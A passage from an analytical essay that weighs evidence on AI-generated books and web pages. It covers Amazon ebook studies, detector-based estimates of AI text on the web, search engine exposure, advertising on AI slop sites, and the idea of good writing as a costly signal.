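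Comparisons within one platform can help separate the effects of AI from those of platform-wide rules. Kim, Jin and Lee (2026), in *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, found that illustrators on the art site Pixiv cut their uploads more if they drew characters with a heavier influx of AI images. A rule that applied equally to all illustrators would not explain that difference. But the illustrators also began drawing a wider range of characters, which would have increased competition in the comparison groups.

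The most reliable solution would need a platform's cooperation. The platform could introduce an upload limit in one randomly chosen set of categories in January, a second set in April and a third in July. Researchers could use the categories still waiting for the limit to measure AI's effect without it. If authors could move a book from a limited category to an unlimited one, the researchers would have to group closely related categories so that they got the limit at the same time.

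If models improve during a study, its average result describes neither the earlier models nor the later ones. If AI books do better in 2025 than in 2023, the models may have improved, the authors may have learned to use them, or better authors may have adopted them. Reimers and Waldfogel separate these explanations by following the same authors and counting how many AI books each had already published. That count had no statistically significant effect, so they attribute the improvement to the technology, though the result doesn't rule out some learning.

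Newer books have also had less time to find readers, which would make the latest models look worse than they are. Reimers and Waldfogel recorded each book's ratings in February and April 2026 and used the growth between those dates to estimate its total six years after release. For the most recent books, they projected more than five years ahead from two months of data.

An experiment could avoid both problems by keeping an old model in use. Researchers would save a copy of a 2023 model that they could run themselves, since companies withdraw old models from their services. They would ask the same writers to complete similar tasks with the old model and a current one, in random order. Readers would then judge all the texts in the same week, without knowing which model had produced each one. Repeating this each year with the same old model would show how much of any change came from the technology.

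## Books since 2022: more titles, lower average quality, thinner earnings

Books are a good test of the two views because ratings and purchases show which new titles readers wanted. Two 2026 studies use this evidence from Amazon. Reimers and Waldfogel cover ebooks of every kind and estimate what readers gained. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, by Tuhin Chakrabarty and three colleagues, covers self-published novels and their earnings.

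### How many new books contain AI text

Amazon sells more than two thirds of the world's ebooks but publishes no complete list of them. Reimers and Waldfogel therefore used its search page to count new English-language ebooks in 30 categories for every month from 2020 to 2025, and found about 10.2 million. They then collected details of 331,360 randomly chosen titles, roughly the same number from each category and month, and weighted them so the results describe the whole market.

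They had no sales figures for these books, so they measured use by how many people had rated each one. In older data that included estimated sales, the correlation between ratings and sales was almost 0.4 a month after publication and 0.6 after seven months, where 1 would be a perfect match. Ratings are therefore a rough guide to one book's sales, but more useful for averages over thousands of books.

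To find AI text, they ran 1,000-word previews of 48,193 of the titles through the detector Pangram. They counted a book as AI unless Pangram classified the whole preview as human. Only about 5% of the books had mixed results, so counting those books differently would have changed little. The last two columns of the table show their yearly totals multiplied by the detected shares.

| Year | New ebooks | Share with AI text | Books with AI text | Other books |
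|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1.29m | Near zero | Hardly any | 1.29m |
| 2023 | 1.76m | 23% | 0.41m | 1.35m |
| 2024 | 1.84m | 34% | 0.62m | 1.22m |
| 2025 | 3.08m | 53% | 1.62m | 1.45m |

Books with AI text account for about nine tenths of the growth in releases since 2022. By late 2025 they made up more than 60% of new ebooks, or at least 180,000 of roughly 300,000 a month. Total releases exceeded their earlier trend by less than that, 100,000 to 140,000 a month. The difference could be books that people used AI for but would have written anyway.

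Growth varied widely by category. In travel, the busiest month of 2025 had nine times as many releases as the busiest month of 2022. Sports and outdoors grew almost sevenfold and self-help fivefold, but literature and fiction grew by about a third, and education and teaching did not grow.

### Why the average fell while the 500th-best book improved

Suppose a category receives 1,000 new books a month. The top 100 get 500 ratings each, the next 300 get 40 each, and the other 600 get five each. AI then adds 2,000 books, of which 200 get 40 ratings each and 1,800 get none. Assume that readers don't give up any old books for new ones.

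| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average ratings per book | 65 | 24 |
| Ratings of the book halfway down the list | 5 | 0 |
| Ratings of the 500th-best book | 5 | 40 |
| Ratings of the 100th-best book | 500 | 500 |

A reader who picks a book at random now does much worse, but one who works down the list from the top finds the same 400 books as before, followed by 200 that are better than the ones that used to come next.

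Reimers and Waldfogel found the same pattern on Amazon. Their estimates imply that when a category's monthly releases doubled, its typical book received about 35% fewer ratings. Yet books ranked below about 600th in their category and month received more than twice as many ratings as books at the same rank had before. The January version of their paper found no measurable improvement among the top 100 books in each category and month, and the May version found none among the top 200. The two versions may differ only because the May version sorts books into wider bands.

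The top 200 books in each of 30 categories every month add up to 72,000 a year, so people who read only popular books will have noticed little improvement. Most reading is also of the most popular books. In the January data, the most-rated tenth of books received about 90% of all ratings. Reimers and Waldfogel estimated that a book ranked 100th in its category and month reaches an average of 2,291 readers in five years through sales and subscription loans, while one ranked 1,000th reaches 397. A few successes raise even these averages, and half of the books ranked 1,000th reach no more than 57 readers. Many of the additional books therefore help hardly anyone, and the others mainly help readers who have unusual tastes or have already read the bestsellers.

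In the podcast episode *The Economics of Book Slop*, Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin discussed the January version, which didn't yet use AI detection. Fradkin, an economist who works for Amazon, objected that the number of ratings measures demand, not quality. A category that becomes fashionable attracts more writers and more ratings even without AI. Platforms also keep changing how they ask buyers for ratings, which can look like a change in sales. He wanted an AI detector run on the successful books before crediting AI with them.

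The May version partly addresses these objections by comparing AI books with other books from the same category and month, which were subject to the same trends and the same requests for ratings. AI books received 61% fewer ratings, and their average score was 0.2 stars lower. Their sales ranks, which don't depend on whether buyers leave ratings, were also worse. But these comparisons measure popularity. For example, a wrong deadline in a guide to a benefits form would lower the guide's rating only if readers noticed the error.

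### Who writes the AI books

To see how much of AI books' lower popularity comes from who writes them, Reimers and Waldfogel collected every ebook released since 2008 in eight narrow subcategories, such as US travel and mysteries with women detectives. They ran the detector on 9,120 of the more recent ebooks.

More than 40% of books by authors who first published after 2022 contained AI text, compared with about 10% of books by authors who had published before then. The share was lower still for authors whose earlier books had done well. The table converts the study's estimates into percentages.

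| Year | Ratings of AI books compared with all other books | Ratings of AI books compared with the same author's other books |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 89% fewer | 35% fewer |
| 2024 | 84% fewer | 30% fewer |
| 2025 | 78% fewer | 29% fewer |

Between 60% and 65% of the gap therefore comes from the choice of authors. The rest may come from AI itself.

The gap between AI books and all other books clearly narrowed between 2023 and 2025. Reimers and Waldfogel credit better technology for narrowing the within-author gap, but its fall from 35% to 29% is much smaller than the margin of error. Better authors taking up AI could explain much of the overall narrowing. The trend is therefore weak evidence that AI books will catch up soon, although models have improved since the last of these books came out.

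The comparison also leaves out authors with more than ten books in the eight subcategories, the group most likely to include people who mass-produce books. In the full collection, each year's tenth most productive author released about 20 books from 2015 to 2022, and more than 100 in 2025. One newcomer had 456 titles with a total of 37 ratings, which fits the description of AI slop and suggests that almost nobody has read them.

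### Why the estimated benefit fell from a half to 7%

Reimers and Waldfogel estimate the value of the new books using a standard economic model of choice, in which each reader picks the book that offers the most enjoyment for its price, or picks nothing. They infer how appealing a book is from how many people use it. The parameter *σ*, between 0 and 1, measures how easily new books replace each other. When *σ* is near 0, readers whose book becomes unavailable tend to give up on new books altogether. When it is near 1, they switch to another new book and lose almost nothing.

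For each year, the model compares the consumer surplus from all that year's new books with the surplus from the non-AI books alone. If *a* is the AI books' share of total use, and new books are a small part of the market, the formula simplifies to a gain of about

1/(1 − *a*)^(1 − *σ*) − 1

Reimers and Waldfogel set *σ* at 0.443, a value from their earlier research. The last column shows the share of use implied by their published gains.

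| Year | AI books' share of titles | Gain in consumer surplus | Implied share of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 23% | 0.44% | 0.8% |
| 2024 | 34% | 3.26% | 5.6% |
| 2025 | 53% | 7.23% | 12% |

In 2025, AI books made up more than half of new titles but received only about an eighth of the use. The continuity view predicts such a gap between supply and attention. But AI books' share of use also rose about fifteenfold in two years. If that growth continued and the books were poor, it would be harder to explain under the continuity view.

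The 7% gain is the most recent published figure, but earlier versions of the same study gave very different ones. The January version compared a hypothetical world where every book was produced under the conditions of 2020 to 2022 with one where every book was produced under those of 2023 to 2025. It did not identify AI books.

| Version | What it compares | Change in consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|
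| January 2026 | The same number of books, with the lower average quality of 2023–25 | −13% |
| January 2026 | The actual increase, from 3.6 to 6.7 million books | +21% |
| January 2026 | Twice as many books as before | +24% |
| January 2026 | Three times as many books as before | +53% |
| Summary of May 1, 2026 | The actual increase | About +5% |
| Summary of May 1, 2026 | Three times as many books | About +10% |
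| Revision of May 2026 | 2025's books with and without the AI books | +7.23% |

The January paper's headline gain of "a quarter to a half" came from the rows for two and three times as many books. In those rows, every change between the two periods counts as an effect of AI, including books by people who didn't use it. The estimates also assume that the higher output would last until every book on sale had been produced under it. The May revision estimates the gain from only one year's AI books, so its figure is smaller.

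NBER's summary makes the same comparisons as the January paper, so a change of question can't explain why its figures differ. It repeats the 13% loss but reports gains only a quarter to a fifth as large, without giving a reason. The model's details therefore affect the result at least as much as the data do. In the May revision, changing *σ* alone moves the gain for 2025 from 3.2% to 9.8%. In the summary of the latest revision, *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products*, Reimers and Waldfogel (2026) say only that the gain was modest. The new title replaces "Quality" with "Usage", which better describes what they measured.

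This kind of model leaves out the time readers spend choosing books, so an additional book can never make a reader worse off. Counting that time could erase a modest gain. Suppose someone gets $100 worth of enjoyment a year from new books, beyond what they pay for them, and AI books add $7.23. If they value their time at $20 an hour, spending 22 more minutes a year choosing books would cancel the gain. The estimate also covers only new books, so it does not mean that people now get 7% more out of reading in general.

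### What novels with AI text earn

Readers can gain from additional books while authors lose. A romance novelist writing as Coral Hart reportedly published more than 200 books under 21 pen names in one year and sold about 50,000 copies, an average of at most 250 each. No single title did well, but other romance writers were competing for the same buyers. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* examines this kind of dilution.

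Chakrabarty and colleagues studied 14,419 self-published novels and other genre fiction released between January 2023 and March 2026. One of the five biggest publishers supplied daily sales data up to June 2026. The researchers obtained the full text of every book from authors, libraries and shops, and ran it through Pangram chapter by chapter. They sorted the books by the percentage of passages that the detector did not classify as human. The sales and revenue in the table cover each book's launch, from any advance orders to 90 days after publication.

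| Passages flagged as AI | Share of titles | Share of copies sold | Share of revenue | Share of the top 5% by early sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 71.7% | 72.5% | 73% |
| Up to 25% | 17.1% | 16.2% | 16.2% | 17% |
| More than 25% | 20.0% | 12.1% | 11.3% | 10% |

Books with substantial AI text (more than 25%) earned on average about half as much as books with none. The pattern changes little with a different cutoff. At 50%, books above the cutoff made up 15% of titles and 7.1% of revenue.

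The middle row is harder to interpret because a single flagged passage moves a novel out of the top row. Pangram reports a false-positive rate of 0.04%. If that rate applied separately to each of 200 passages in a novel, about 8% of novels written entirely by humans would have at least one false flag. The bottom row is more reliable because a few false flags could hardly push a novel past 25%.

Some books with substantial AI text sold very well. The most successful earned $643,000 from 80,431 copies, before Amazon took its share, and each of the top 15 earned at least $220,000. These books had willing buyers, so they are poor examples of slop. Books with substantial AI text grew from almost none of the sample's sales in early 2023 to about 20% in the second quarter of 2026. By then they also made up 31% of new entries to the top 25 in each genre.

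Chakrabarty and colleagues compiled these top 25s themselves instead of using Amazon's charts. They ranked only the books in their sample, none of which was published before 2023. A reader in 2026 could still buy a thriller from 2015, so books with AI text must have a smaller share of the whole market than of the sample. The size of the change is less certain than its direction.

The extra output came from many authors. Of 824 authors who had published at least one book with substantial AI text, 311 released books faster afterward. Among the 385 who later published more such books, the most productive quarter wrote about 60% of those books.

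### What the 38-fold growth measures

According to the study, the number of released books grew 38.3-fold between the first quarter of 2023 and the first quarter of 2026. The number of books that sold at least one copy in a quarter grew 19.2-fold, while copies sold grew 7.3-fold and revenue grew 8.9-fold. Revenue per selling book therefore fell by more than half, which looks like strong evidence of dilution.

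Much of this growth, however, comes from starting the count in January 2023. The count of released books is cumulative, so it would have grown 13-fold over those 13 quarters even if authors had released the same number of books in each one. It grew 38.3-fold, which means that an average quarter had about three times as many releases as the first (38.3 / 13 ≈ 2.9). That is a large increase, similar to the one Reimers and Waldfogel found across Amazon.

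The starting date affects revenue as well, because books usually sell best when they are new. Suppose authors release 100 novels every quarter, and each earns $100 in its first quarter and $20 in every later one. Average revenue in the first quarter is $100 per novel. In the 13th quarter, the 100 new novels earn $10,000 and the 1,200 older ones earn $24,000, so the average is about $26. That is a 74% drop, although newer novels earn as much as the first ones did at the same age.

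Chakrabarty and colleagues avoid this problem by also comparing books' launch revenue, so that novels from 2023 and 2025 are both measured when new. Revenue per book rose in 2024 but was lower for 2025 releases than for 2023 releases in six of the eight genres. Among books with no AI text, it was lower in seven. This is the study's best evidence that human authors are losing income, because weak AI books aren't included in that average and so can't directly pull it down.

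A change in who writes without AI could lower that average, though. Suppose five authors earn $2,000 per book and five earn $500, an average of $1,250. If two of the higher earners start using AI, the average for the other eight falls to about $1,060, although nobody earns less. Reimers and Waldfogel's evidence suggests that this is not the main explanation, because successful authors were less likely to use AI. The group writing without AI would therefore lose a larger share of its less successful authors, which would raise its average. An influx of inexperienced authors writing without AI could still lower it.

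It is harder to show that AI caused the fall. Launch revenue for books with no AI text fell in every genre except fantasy and horror, where it rose by 35%. AI use spread to that genre last and was lowest there, which fits the idea that AI books dilute other books' earnings, but a fashion for fantasy would have the same effect. Books with no AI text also held about 88% of top-25 places where AI books were rarest and 63% where they were most common. Some of that difference arises simply because other books make up a smaller share of a genre with more AI books.

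The gap between books with and without AI text was also smaller in genres where more titles belonged to Kindle Unlimited, Amazon's subscription service. Subscribers pay about $12 a month and can read another novel at no extra cost, which may make them more willing to try an unknown author. But the sales data don't separate loans from purchases, and the study calculates revenue by multiplying copies by price, so its figures are better for comparing books than for estimating what authors earned.

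These results may matter in court, where American judges are deciding whether AI companies may train models on books without permission. One test is the effect on the market for those books. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Chhabria said dilution could decide such cases, but he found no evidence of it in that one. Chakrabarty and colleagues provide the kind of evidence he found missing, though it shows an association and does not prove causation.

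### How the two studies fit together

Reimers and Waldfogel found AI text in 53% of the ebooks released on Amazon in 2025, while Chakrabarty and colleagues found substantial AI text in 20% of the novels they studied. Much of the difference comes from definitions and dates. Counting Amazon ebooks from 2023 to 2025 together lowers the first figure to about 40%, and counting every novel with any flagged passage raises the second to 37%.

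These adjusted figures are so close partly by luck. The Amazon-wide sample includes travel guides and computer manuals, which contain AI text more often than most fiction does. It also includes books that never sell, whereas Chakrabarty and colleagues left out any title that had never ranked among Amazon's top 1.5 million, which excluded much of the least successful AI output. But they checked whole books, and a 1,000-word preview will often miss a few AI passages in the middle of a novel. The higher share of AI books in the Amazon-wide sample and the better detection in the novels seem to have roughly offset each other.

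The two studies disagree more seriously about human authors. Reimers and Waldfogel found that books without AI text received about as many ratings as before, and that authors who had started before 2023 were releasing more books. Chakrabarty and colleagues found that books without AI text earned less. Lower prices could explain the difference, since a book can keep its readers and still earn less. Another possible reason is that the studies use different kinds of average.

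Suppose ten books have 1,000 readers each and 90 books have five. If the ten popular books lose half their readers, average readership falls by 48%. Reimers and Waldfogel average the logarithms of ratings, which gives a percentage change in an obscure book's ratings the same weight as one in a bestseller's. By that measure, readership falls by only 7%. Dilution that mostly hurt the more successful human authors could therefore clearly reduce revenue while barely changing the typical number of ratings. Neither study tests this explanation directly.

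A larger output doesn't prove that authors are doing well, either. An author who used to publish two books a year at $1,000 each has to publish three to earn the same amount when each earns $667. Readers gain a third book to choose from, but the author does 50% more work. Authors may also have finished some of the additional books a year or two earlier than they otherwise would have, in which case output will eventually slow down. For now, the results favor the continuity view's optimism about readers and the shift view's concern about authors.

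In the image market, AI crowded out other work, which shows that human output can also shrink. Goldberg and Lam (2025), in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, compared one marketplace before and after it began accepting labeled AI images, and attributed its gains in quality and variety to the arrival of many new sellers. Reimers and Waldfogel suggested that the results may differ from those for books partly because the studies count different things. If an established artist switches to AI, the count of images made without AI falls, but the count of that artist's work does not.

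### Amazon's upload limits

Amazon restricts supply mainly by limiting how many books an author may upload per day. The limit was three in September 2023, when the Guardian reported it, and a daily limit still applies, according to Reimers and Waldfogel's May 2026 revision. At three a day, one account could publish 1,095 books a year, about ten times as many as the tenth most productive author released in 2025 in the eight subcategories. About 3,300 accounts could produce all 300,000 of Amazon's monthly releases within that limit. The limit may stop someone from uploading thousands of books in a weekend, but it does little to prevent dilution.

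Amazon also requires authors to tell it about AI-generated text in a book, even if they edited the text heavily, but not about using AI only for assistance. It does not share this information with buyers, and none of the 14,419 novels included a disclosure about whether they contained AI text. Readers who prefer to avoid such books therefore have to rely on reviews and the author's reputation, which a new author's first book lacks.

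## Web pages: how much is machine-written and how much is seen

Nobody keeps a record for the whole web comparable to Amazon's count of how many people rated each book. Researchers sample pages from an archive, estimate how many contain AI text, and look elsewhere for evidence of what people read. Most use Common Crawl, a nonprofit that copies billions of public pages roughly once a month.

### About a quarter of existing pages

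Visokay and colleagues sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots taken between January 2019 and August 2026. After correcting for detector errors, they estimate that 23.6% of pages in the last snapshot contained text that AI had generated or edited. The share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year from February 2023 to January 2025, then by 8.1 points a year.

They counted only pages with at least 500 characters of main text, about 80 English words, so their estimate leaves out most short comments and posts. The 24% also includes pages that a person wrote and AI edited, like the housing adviser's guide, so it is not an estimate of slop.

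| Pages in August 2026 | Share with AI text |
|---|---|
| On the best-linked sites | 11.6% |
| On the least-linked sites | 27.5% |
| In English only | 32.8% |
| With no English | 17.0% |
| On .com sites | 29.5% |
| On .org sites | 14.6% |
| On .edu sites | 6.1% |
| On .gov sites | 5.8% |

The two least-linked of the study's six groups of sites account for 79% of the increase in AI text since December 2021, but they also hold 70.5% of all pages. AI text rose by 24 percentage points in these groups and 16 elsewhere, a smaller difference than one might expect from the 79% figure. Many of these sites are not content farms but ordinary sites that belong to small businesses and local organizations, such as a dog-walking service in Louisville and a French roofing contractor.

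Weighting each group by its PageRank-estimated exposure instead of its page count lowers the overall share of AI text from 24% to between 16% and 21%. This rough calculation from the study's figures suggests that links alone reduce readers' exposure to AI text only modestly.

The recent acceleration is less certain than the overall rise. Visokay and colleagues assume that the detectors' error rates changed only once after 2021, and other reasonable versions of their model with that assumption give an August 2026 share between 22% and 24%. In a smaller trial, they let the false-positive rate drift over time, as it might if people began to write more like chatbots. The final estimate then fell to between 9% and 22%, and the late growth became a decline. Both versions fitted the data about equally well.

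### Why new articles can level off while the total rises

Graphite's *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* (2026) seems to contradict this acceleration. Graphite found that AI mainly wrote 36% of new English articles a year after ChatGPT's release, 49.6% in early 2025, and 49.9% a year later. The company sells search marketing services, so it has a commercial interest in what businesses believe about AI articles. But it describes its methods in some detail and averaged the results of three commercial detectors.

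Graphite took 55,400 dated articles and listicles from Common Crawl. Each detector it used wrongly flagged less than 2% of those published before ChatGPT as AI-generated. On average, each missed less than 2% of the articles that Graphite generated with three recent models. Graphite didn't test AI drafts edited by a person, which may be harder to detect.

The two studies count different things. Graphite counts newly published articles that are mainly AI-written, while Visokay and colleagues count all existing pages, old and new, with any AI-generated or AI-edited text. If *s* is the share of all pages with AI text, *f* the share of new pages with it, and *g* the share of the web that is new each year, then *s* changes in a year by

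*g*(*f* − *s*)

If old pages disappear at random, the share of all web pages that contain AI text keeps rising as long as it is below the share among new pages, even if the share among new pages never changes. Suppose the web has 1,000 pages, of which 100 contain AI text. Each year 200 random pages disappear and 200 new ones replace them, half with AI text. After one year, about 180 of the 1,000 pages contain AI text.

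| Year | New pages with AI text | All pages with AI text | Rise in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 10% | |
| 1 | 50% | 18% | 8 points |
| 2 | 50% | 24.4% | 6.4 points |
| 3 | 50% | 29.5% | 5.1 points |

The total rises more slowly each year, so a flat share of new articles can explain why AI text is still spreading, but not why it is spreading faster.

The machine-written share of new articles was still rising before 2025, which could be part of the explanation, but it would not account for growth on English pages increasing from 6.7 to 10.8 percentage points a year. In Visokay and colleagues' first period, that share averaged roughly 35%, while about 9% of all English pages contained AI text. In the second period, the two averages were about 50% and 24%. The gap was 26 points in both periods, so growth should have stayed at 6.7 points a year.

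Something else must have changed. A larger share of archived pages may now be new, because AI lets people publish more pages or rewrite old ones. Shops and small businesses may have started using AI later than article publishers. More writers may also be using AI for light edits, which Graphite's definition largely excludes. Or the detectors may be making more mistakes, in which case some of the acceleration isn't real.

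### Other counts

Three other studies help to check these figures. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Pew Research Center, took 10,000 English pages from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) used the Internet Archive, another collection of saved pages, to study websites when they were new. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) looked for whole sites that machines had mostly written.

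| Study | What it counts | Date | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | English pages with enough text, any AI writing or editing | August 2026 | 32.8% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | All English pages, significant signs of AI | July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages dated after ChatGPT's release | July 2026 | 35% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | New English websites, AI-generated or AI-assisted | Mid-2025 | 35% |
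| Graphite | New English articles, mainly AI | Early 2026 | 49.9% |
| He and Govindan | English sites, mostly machine-written | Early 2026 | 20.9% |

The gap between Visokay and colleagues' 32.8% and Pew's 10% is surprising because both studies used the same free version of the detector Pangram on English pages from the same archive. Much of the gap comes from which pages each study counted. Only about 58% of pages in the archive have enough text to be included in Visokay and colleagues' study. If the rest contain no AI text, the 32.8% falls to 19% of all pages. Pew also counted only the pages the detector flagged, and the detector catches only about 72.5% of machine text. Counting the same way would reduce the 19% to about 14%. Visokay and colleagues make a similar comparison and get 13% to 19%, still above Pew's figure.

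Pew Research Center probably also missed more AI text than the other study. Pew gave the detector each page's whole body text and set its own threshold. It flagged only about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, compared with 4.5% of English-only pages in the other study, which suggests its settings were stricter. Pew's 35% figure for newer pages has another weakness, because only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date.

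The Pew figures support the acceleration. On .com sites, the flagged share rose by about 1.9 percentage points a year from the first half of 2023 to the first half of 2025, and by 3.9 points in the following year. But both studies use the same detector, so if it has begun to flag more human-written pages, both overstate the increase.

Bestvater and colleagues also counted words and punctuation that chatbots use especially often, a method that requires no detector. On pages dated after ChatGPT's release, words such as "delve" and "tapestry" rose from 12 to 26 per 10,000 words between early 2023 and early 2024. They have stayed between 23 and 29 since, which fits Graphite's plateau. However, em dashes rose from 6 to 11 per 10,000 words between early 2025 and early 2026, which fits the acceleration. Newer models may use different words and more dashes, so these counts can't establish whether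 the growth of machine-written text has plateaued or accelerated.

He and Govindan used a different detector, Binoculars, which is unreliable on single web pages. They reduced its errors by combining its scores for 15 pages from each site. In their tests, this cut the share of mostly machine-written sites it missed from about 15% with one page to 1.5%. With 15 pages, it wrongly flagged 0.12% of human-written sites. They found that mostly machine-written sites grew from 2.0% of the total in late 2022 to 20.9% in early 2026. The true share is probably higher, because Binoculars often misses text from the newest models.

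Their count comes closer to measuring slop than the others, since it excludes sites where people used AI only to polish their own writing. Compared with other sites, the mostly machine-written ones more often sold goods or services and less often tried to win regular readers, for example through subscriptions. Many of them shared an owner. These traits are signs of a business that depends on one-off visits, though a useful online shop can share them.

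### Whether web pages have become less accurate

Dolezal and colleagues tested whether months with more AI text also had more false statements. They found no significant link, although 75% of the American adults they surveyed believed they were seeing more false information as AI text spread.

The study rules out a very large and steady rise in errors, but its test could hardly have detected a moderate one. Fifty fact-checkers each assessed claims from five articles, which gives at most 250 articles over 33 months. That is fewer than eight a month, so one unusually bad article could change a month's result.

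Dolezal and colleagues found that AI pages were more similar to each other in meaning than other pages were, and much more cheerful in tone. Neither difference makes a page useless, but someone who opens five guides to a benefits form that all make the same points gains little from the last four.

### What search engines show

Graphite's *How Does AI-Generated Content Perform in Search and Answer Engines?* (2025) examined the first two pages of Google results for 31,493 search terms in June 2025. AI had generated 14% of the articles there, and people had written the rest. Among the articles ranked first, the AI share was 7%.

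These shares are probably too high because they include false positives. According to Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025), the detector wrongly flagged 4.2% of human articles as AI and missed 0.6% of AI ones. Correcting for both errors lowers the AI share from 14% to about 10%, and the AI share among first-place articles from 7% to about 3%.

Comparing this 10% with the half of new articles that AI writes probably overstates how much AI writing Google filters out, because search results also include older pages, which have had longer to gather links. About 20% of all English pages contained AI text in June 2025, judging by Visokay and colleagues' figures. An AI page was a little under half as likely as a human one to reach the results when measured against that 20%, and only about a ninth as likely when measured against new articles. The true figure is probably between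 the two, since Graphite looked only at articles and Visokay and colleagues included lightly edited pages.

AI articles may rank lower because they are newer or appear on sites with few links, so even a large difference wouldn't show that Google recognizes poor writing. If age is the main reason, their share of results will rise over the next few years without any change in Google's filter. Graphite also had no data on how many people clicked on each result, and it used only one AI detector.

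Between February and August 2025, He and Govindan studied another search engine, Bing. They searched for the titles of 10,000 how-to articles and collected the top 20 results for each. Of the 18,169 sites they could classify, 13.6% were mostly machine-written. About two thirds of the searches returned at least one such site.

If those sites were spread at random across the searches, they would make up about one result in 18. This is lower than their share of sites because a few large sites appear repeatedly in the results. The actual share of results could be higher if machine-written sites cluster around certain subjects, or if many of the sites that He and Govindan couldn't classify were also machine-written.

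Both searches took place in 2025, and the amount of AI text on the web has grown considerably since then. Their results support the continuity view's prediction that weak text will make up a smaller share of what people see than of what is published, but they don't show whether filters have kept up in 2026.

### Google's rule on mass-produced pages

In March 2024 Google introduced a rule against "scaled content abuse", which means producing many pages mainly to manipulate search rankings instead of helping people. The rule applies whether people, machines or both wrote the pages, so a company that orders thousands of near-useless kettle articles from freelancers breaks it. The rule doesn't forbid using AI to write a single helpful guide. Google can lower the ranking of sites that break the rule or remove them from its results.

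With this approach, Google doesn't have to prove that a machine wrote a particular page, but it still has to infer the publisher's purpose. That is easiest when one site publishes thousands of similar pages. A publisher can make the pattern less obvious by spreading the pages across many sites.

Google said in April 2024 that the rule and accompanying ranking changes had reduced low-quality, unoriginal content in its results by 45%. Google measured this itself and didn't separate the rule's effect from that of the ranking changes. Graphite found that AI articles made up 12% of search results in May 2024 and 14% in June 2025, but it used different detectors in the two years, so the figures are hard to compare.

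Graphite suggests that the supply of AI articles leveled off because publishers learned that such articles rank poorly in search. Its earlier research dated the plateau to May 2024, soon after Google's changes, which would fit this explanation. Its newer study, which used three detectors instead of one, dates the plateau to early 2025. The timing is therefore weak evidence that Google's changes discouraged publishers. Those who get their visitors from social media or paid links also have less reason to care about Google's ranking.

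### How much advertising reaches AI slop

According to Flynn and Fischer, DoubleVerify, a company that checks where advertisements appear, found that the number of AI slop sites rose more than fivefold between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, while their traffic quadrupled. Average traffic per site therefore fell by about a fifth or more. This decline hadn't stopped the growth by September, when slop pages requested more than four times as many advertisements as in January.

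Requests can rise faster than readership because one visit can trigger many of them. Mediaweek reports that a page in one network DoubleVerify investigated could contain dozens of slides, each with several advertisements that refreshed every few seconds. If each visit triggered 100 requests, September's 834 million requests would come from about 8 million visits. Even if every request earned half a cent, the amount assumed earlier for a whole page view, the month's total would be about $4.2 million.

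Axios' *Fraudsters create 200+ AI slop websites in one operation* (2026) reports that a single group ran this network of more than 200 sites and left its instructions to the AI visible in their code. Mediaweek puts the cost of each article at less than $2.25. That is far more than the few cents it costs to generate the text alone, perhaps because the system also made realistic pictures, but less than a sixth of what Demand Media paid a freelancer per article.

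In DoubleVerify's *Global Study* (2026), more than half of marketers said they were concerned about advertising beside low-quality AI content. DoubleVerify benefits from this concern because it sells software that helps advertisers avoid such content. Two advertising industry groups and the firm Fiducia found that AI slop received only 1.3% to 2.4% of the spending they measured on automatically traded ads on the open web, according to EMARKETER's *AI slop exposes a blind spot in programmatic advertising*.

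That share is small next to the fifth of sites that He and Govindan found to be mostly machine-written. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since many of those sites sell products and carry no advertising, and some may be useful. Still, the small share of advertising money is another sign that AI slop gets much less attention than its volume would suggest.

The analysis also suggests that advertisers' filters often fail to catch slop. Visitors had a chance to see 77.2% of the advertisements on slop pages, compared with 74.9% on pages it considered clean. Only 0.05% of the traffic to slop was invalid, a category that includes automated visits, compared with 0.32% elsewhere. After a further adjustment, the usual measures classed slop as premium more than 70% of the time. Those measures check whether a real person could see an advertisement, not whether the article beside it was useful.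 The low rate of invalid traffic also suggests that most visitors to these pages are people.

### Pages written for chatbots

Some publishers now write mainly for chatbots that search the web before answering. The industry calls this generative engine optimization (GEO). Flynn and Fischer link it to the growth of slop sites, as brands and publishers compete to influence what chatbots recommend.

Chatbots that draw on web pages change how a page can make money. Suppose a company that sells kettle descaler publishes 200 articles comparing descalers, and all of them rank its own product first. If a chatbot relies on these articles when someone asks what to buy, the company may gain a customer who never opens one. The articles need no ads and hardly any human visitors, so traffic counts would miss their influence.

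In 2025, Graphite also asked ChatGPT and the search service Perplexity questions based on 1,000 search terms, and classified 18% of the articles they cited as AI-generated. Correcting for the detector's errors gives about 14%, somewhat more than the 10% in Google's results. The questions covered fewer subjects than the Google searches did, so the difference may not mean much. Neither figure measures how often a cited article was wrong or changed the chatbot's answer.

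A chatbot that reads articles on someone's behalf is the kind of filter supporters of the continuity view hope for. But it can hide signs that would have put a reader off, such as a page crowded with advertisements or 200 articles that praise the same descaler. A reader who sees only the answer has to rely on the chatbot to detect those signs.

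## Whether good writing still shows ability or effort

Employers and editors have long used good writing as a rough guide to things they can't observe directly, such as whether an applicant knows the job or a scientist has been careful. Economists call this a *costly signal*, a visible sign of quality that people can trust because good producers can give it more easily than bad ones. If language models make good writing equally easy for everyone, filters that rely on it will stop working, which would give the shift view a strong example of a new mechanism.

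### Why a good letter used to mean something

The economist Michael Spence set out the theory in *Job Market Signaling* (1973). His main example was education, but the theory applies equally well to letters. Suppose a bakery wants a freelancer to repair its website. An able freelancer's work would be worth $120 to the bakery and a weak one's $60, and there are equal numbers of each. An able freelancer quickly sees what is wrong with the site and can write a convincing letter about it in $20 worth of time, while a weak one would need $80 worth to write one as convincing. The bakery pays $120 to a freelancer who sends such a letter and $60 to one who doesn't.

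| | Able freelancer | Weak freelancer |
|---|---|---|
| Extra pay for sending a good letter | $60 | $60 |
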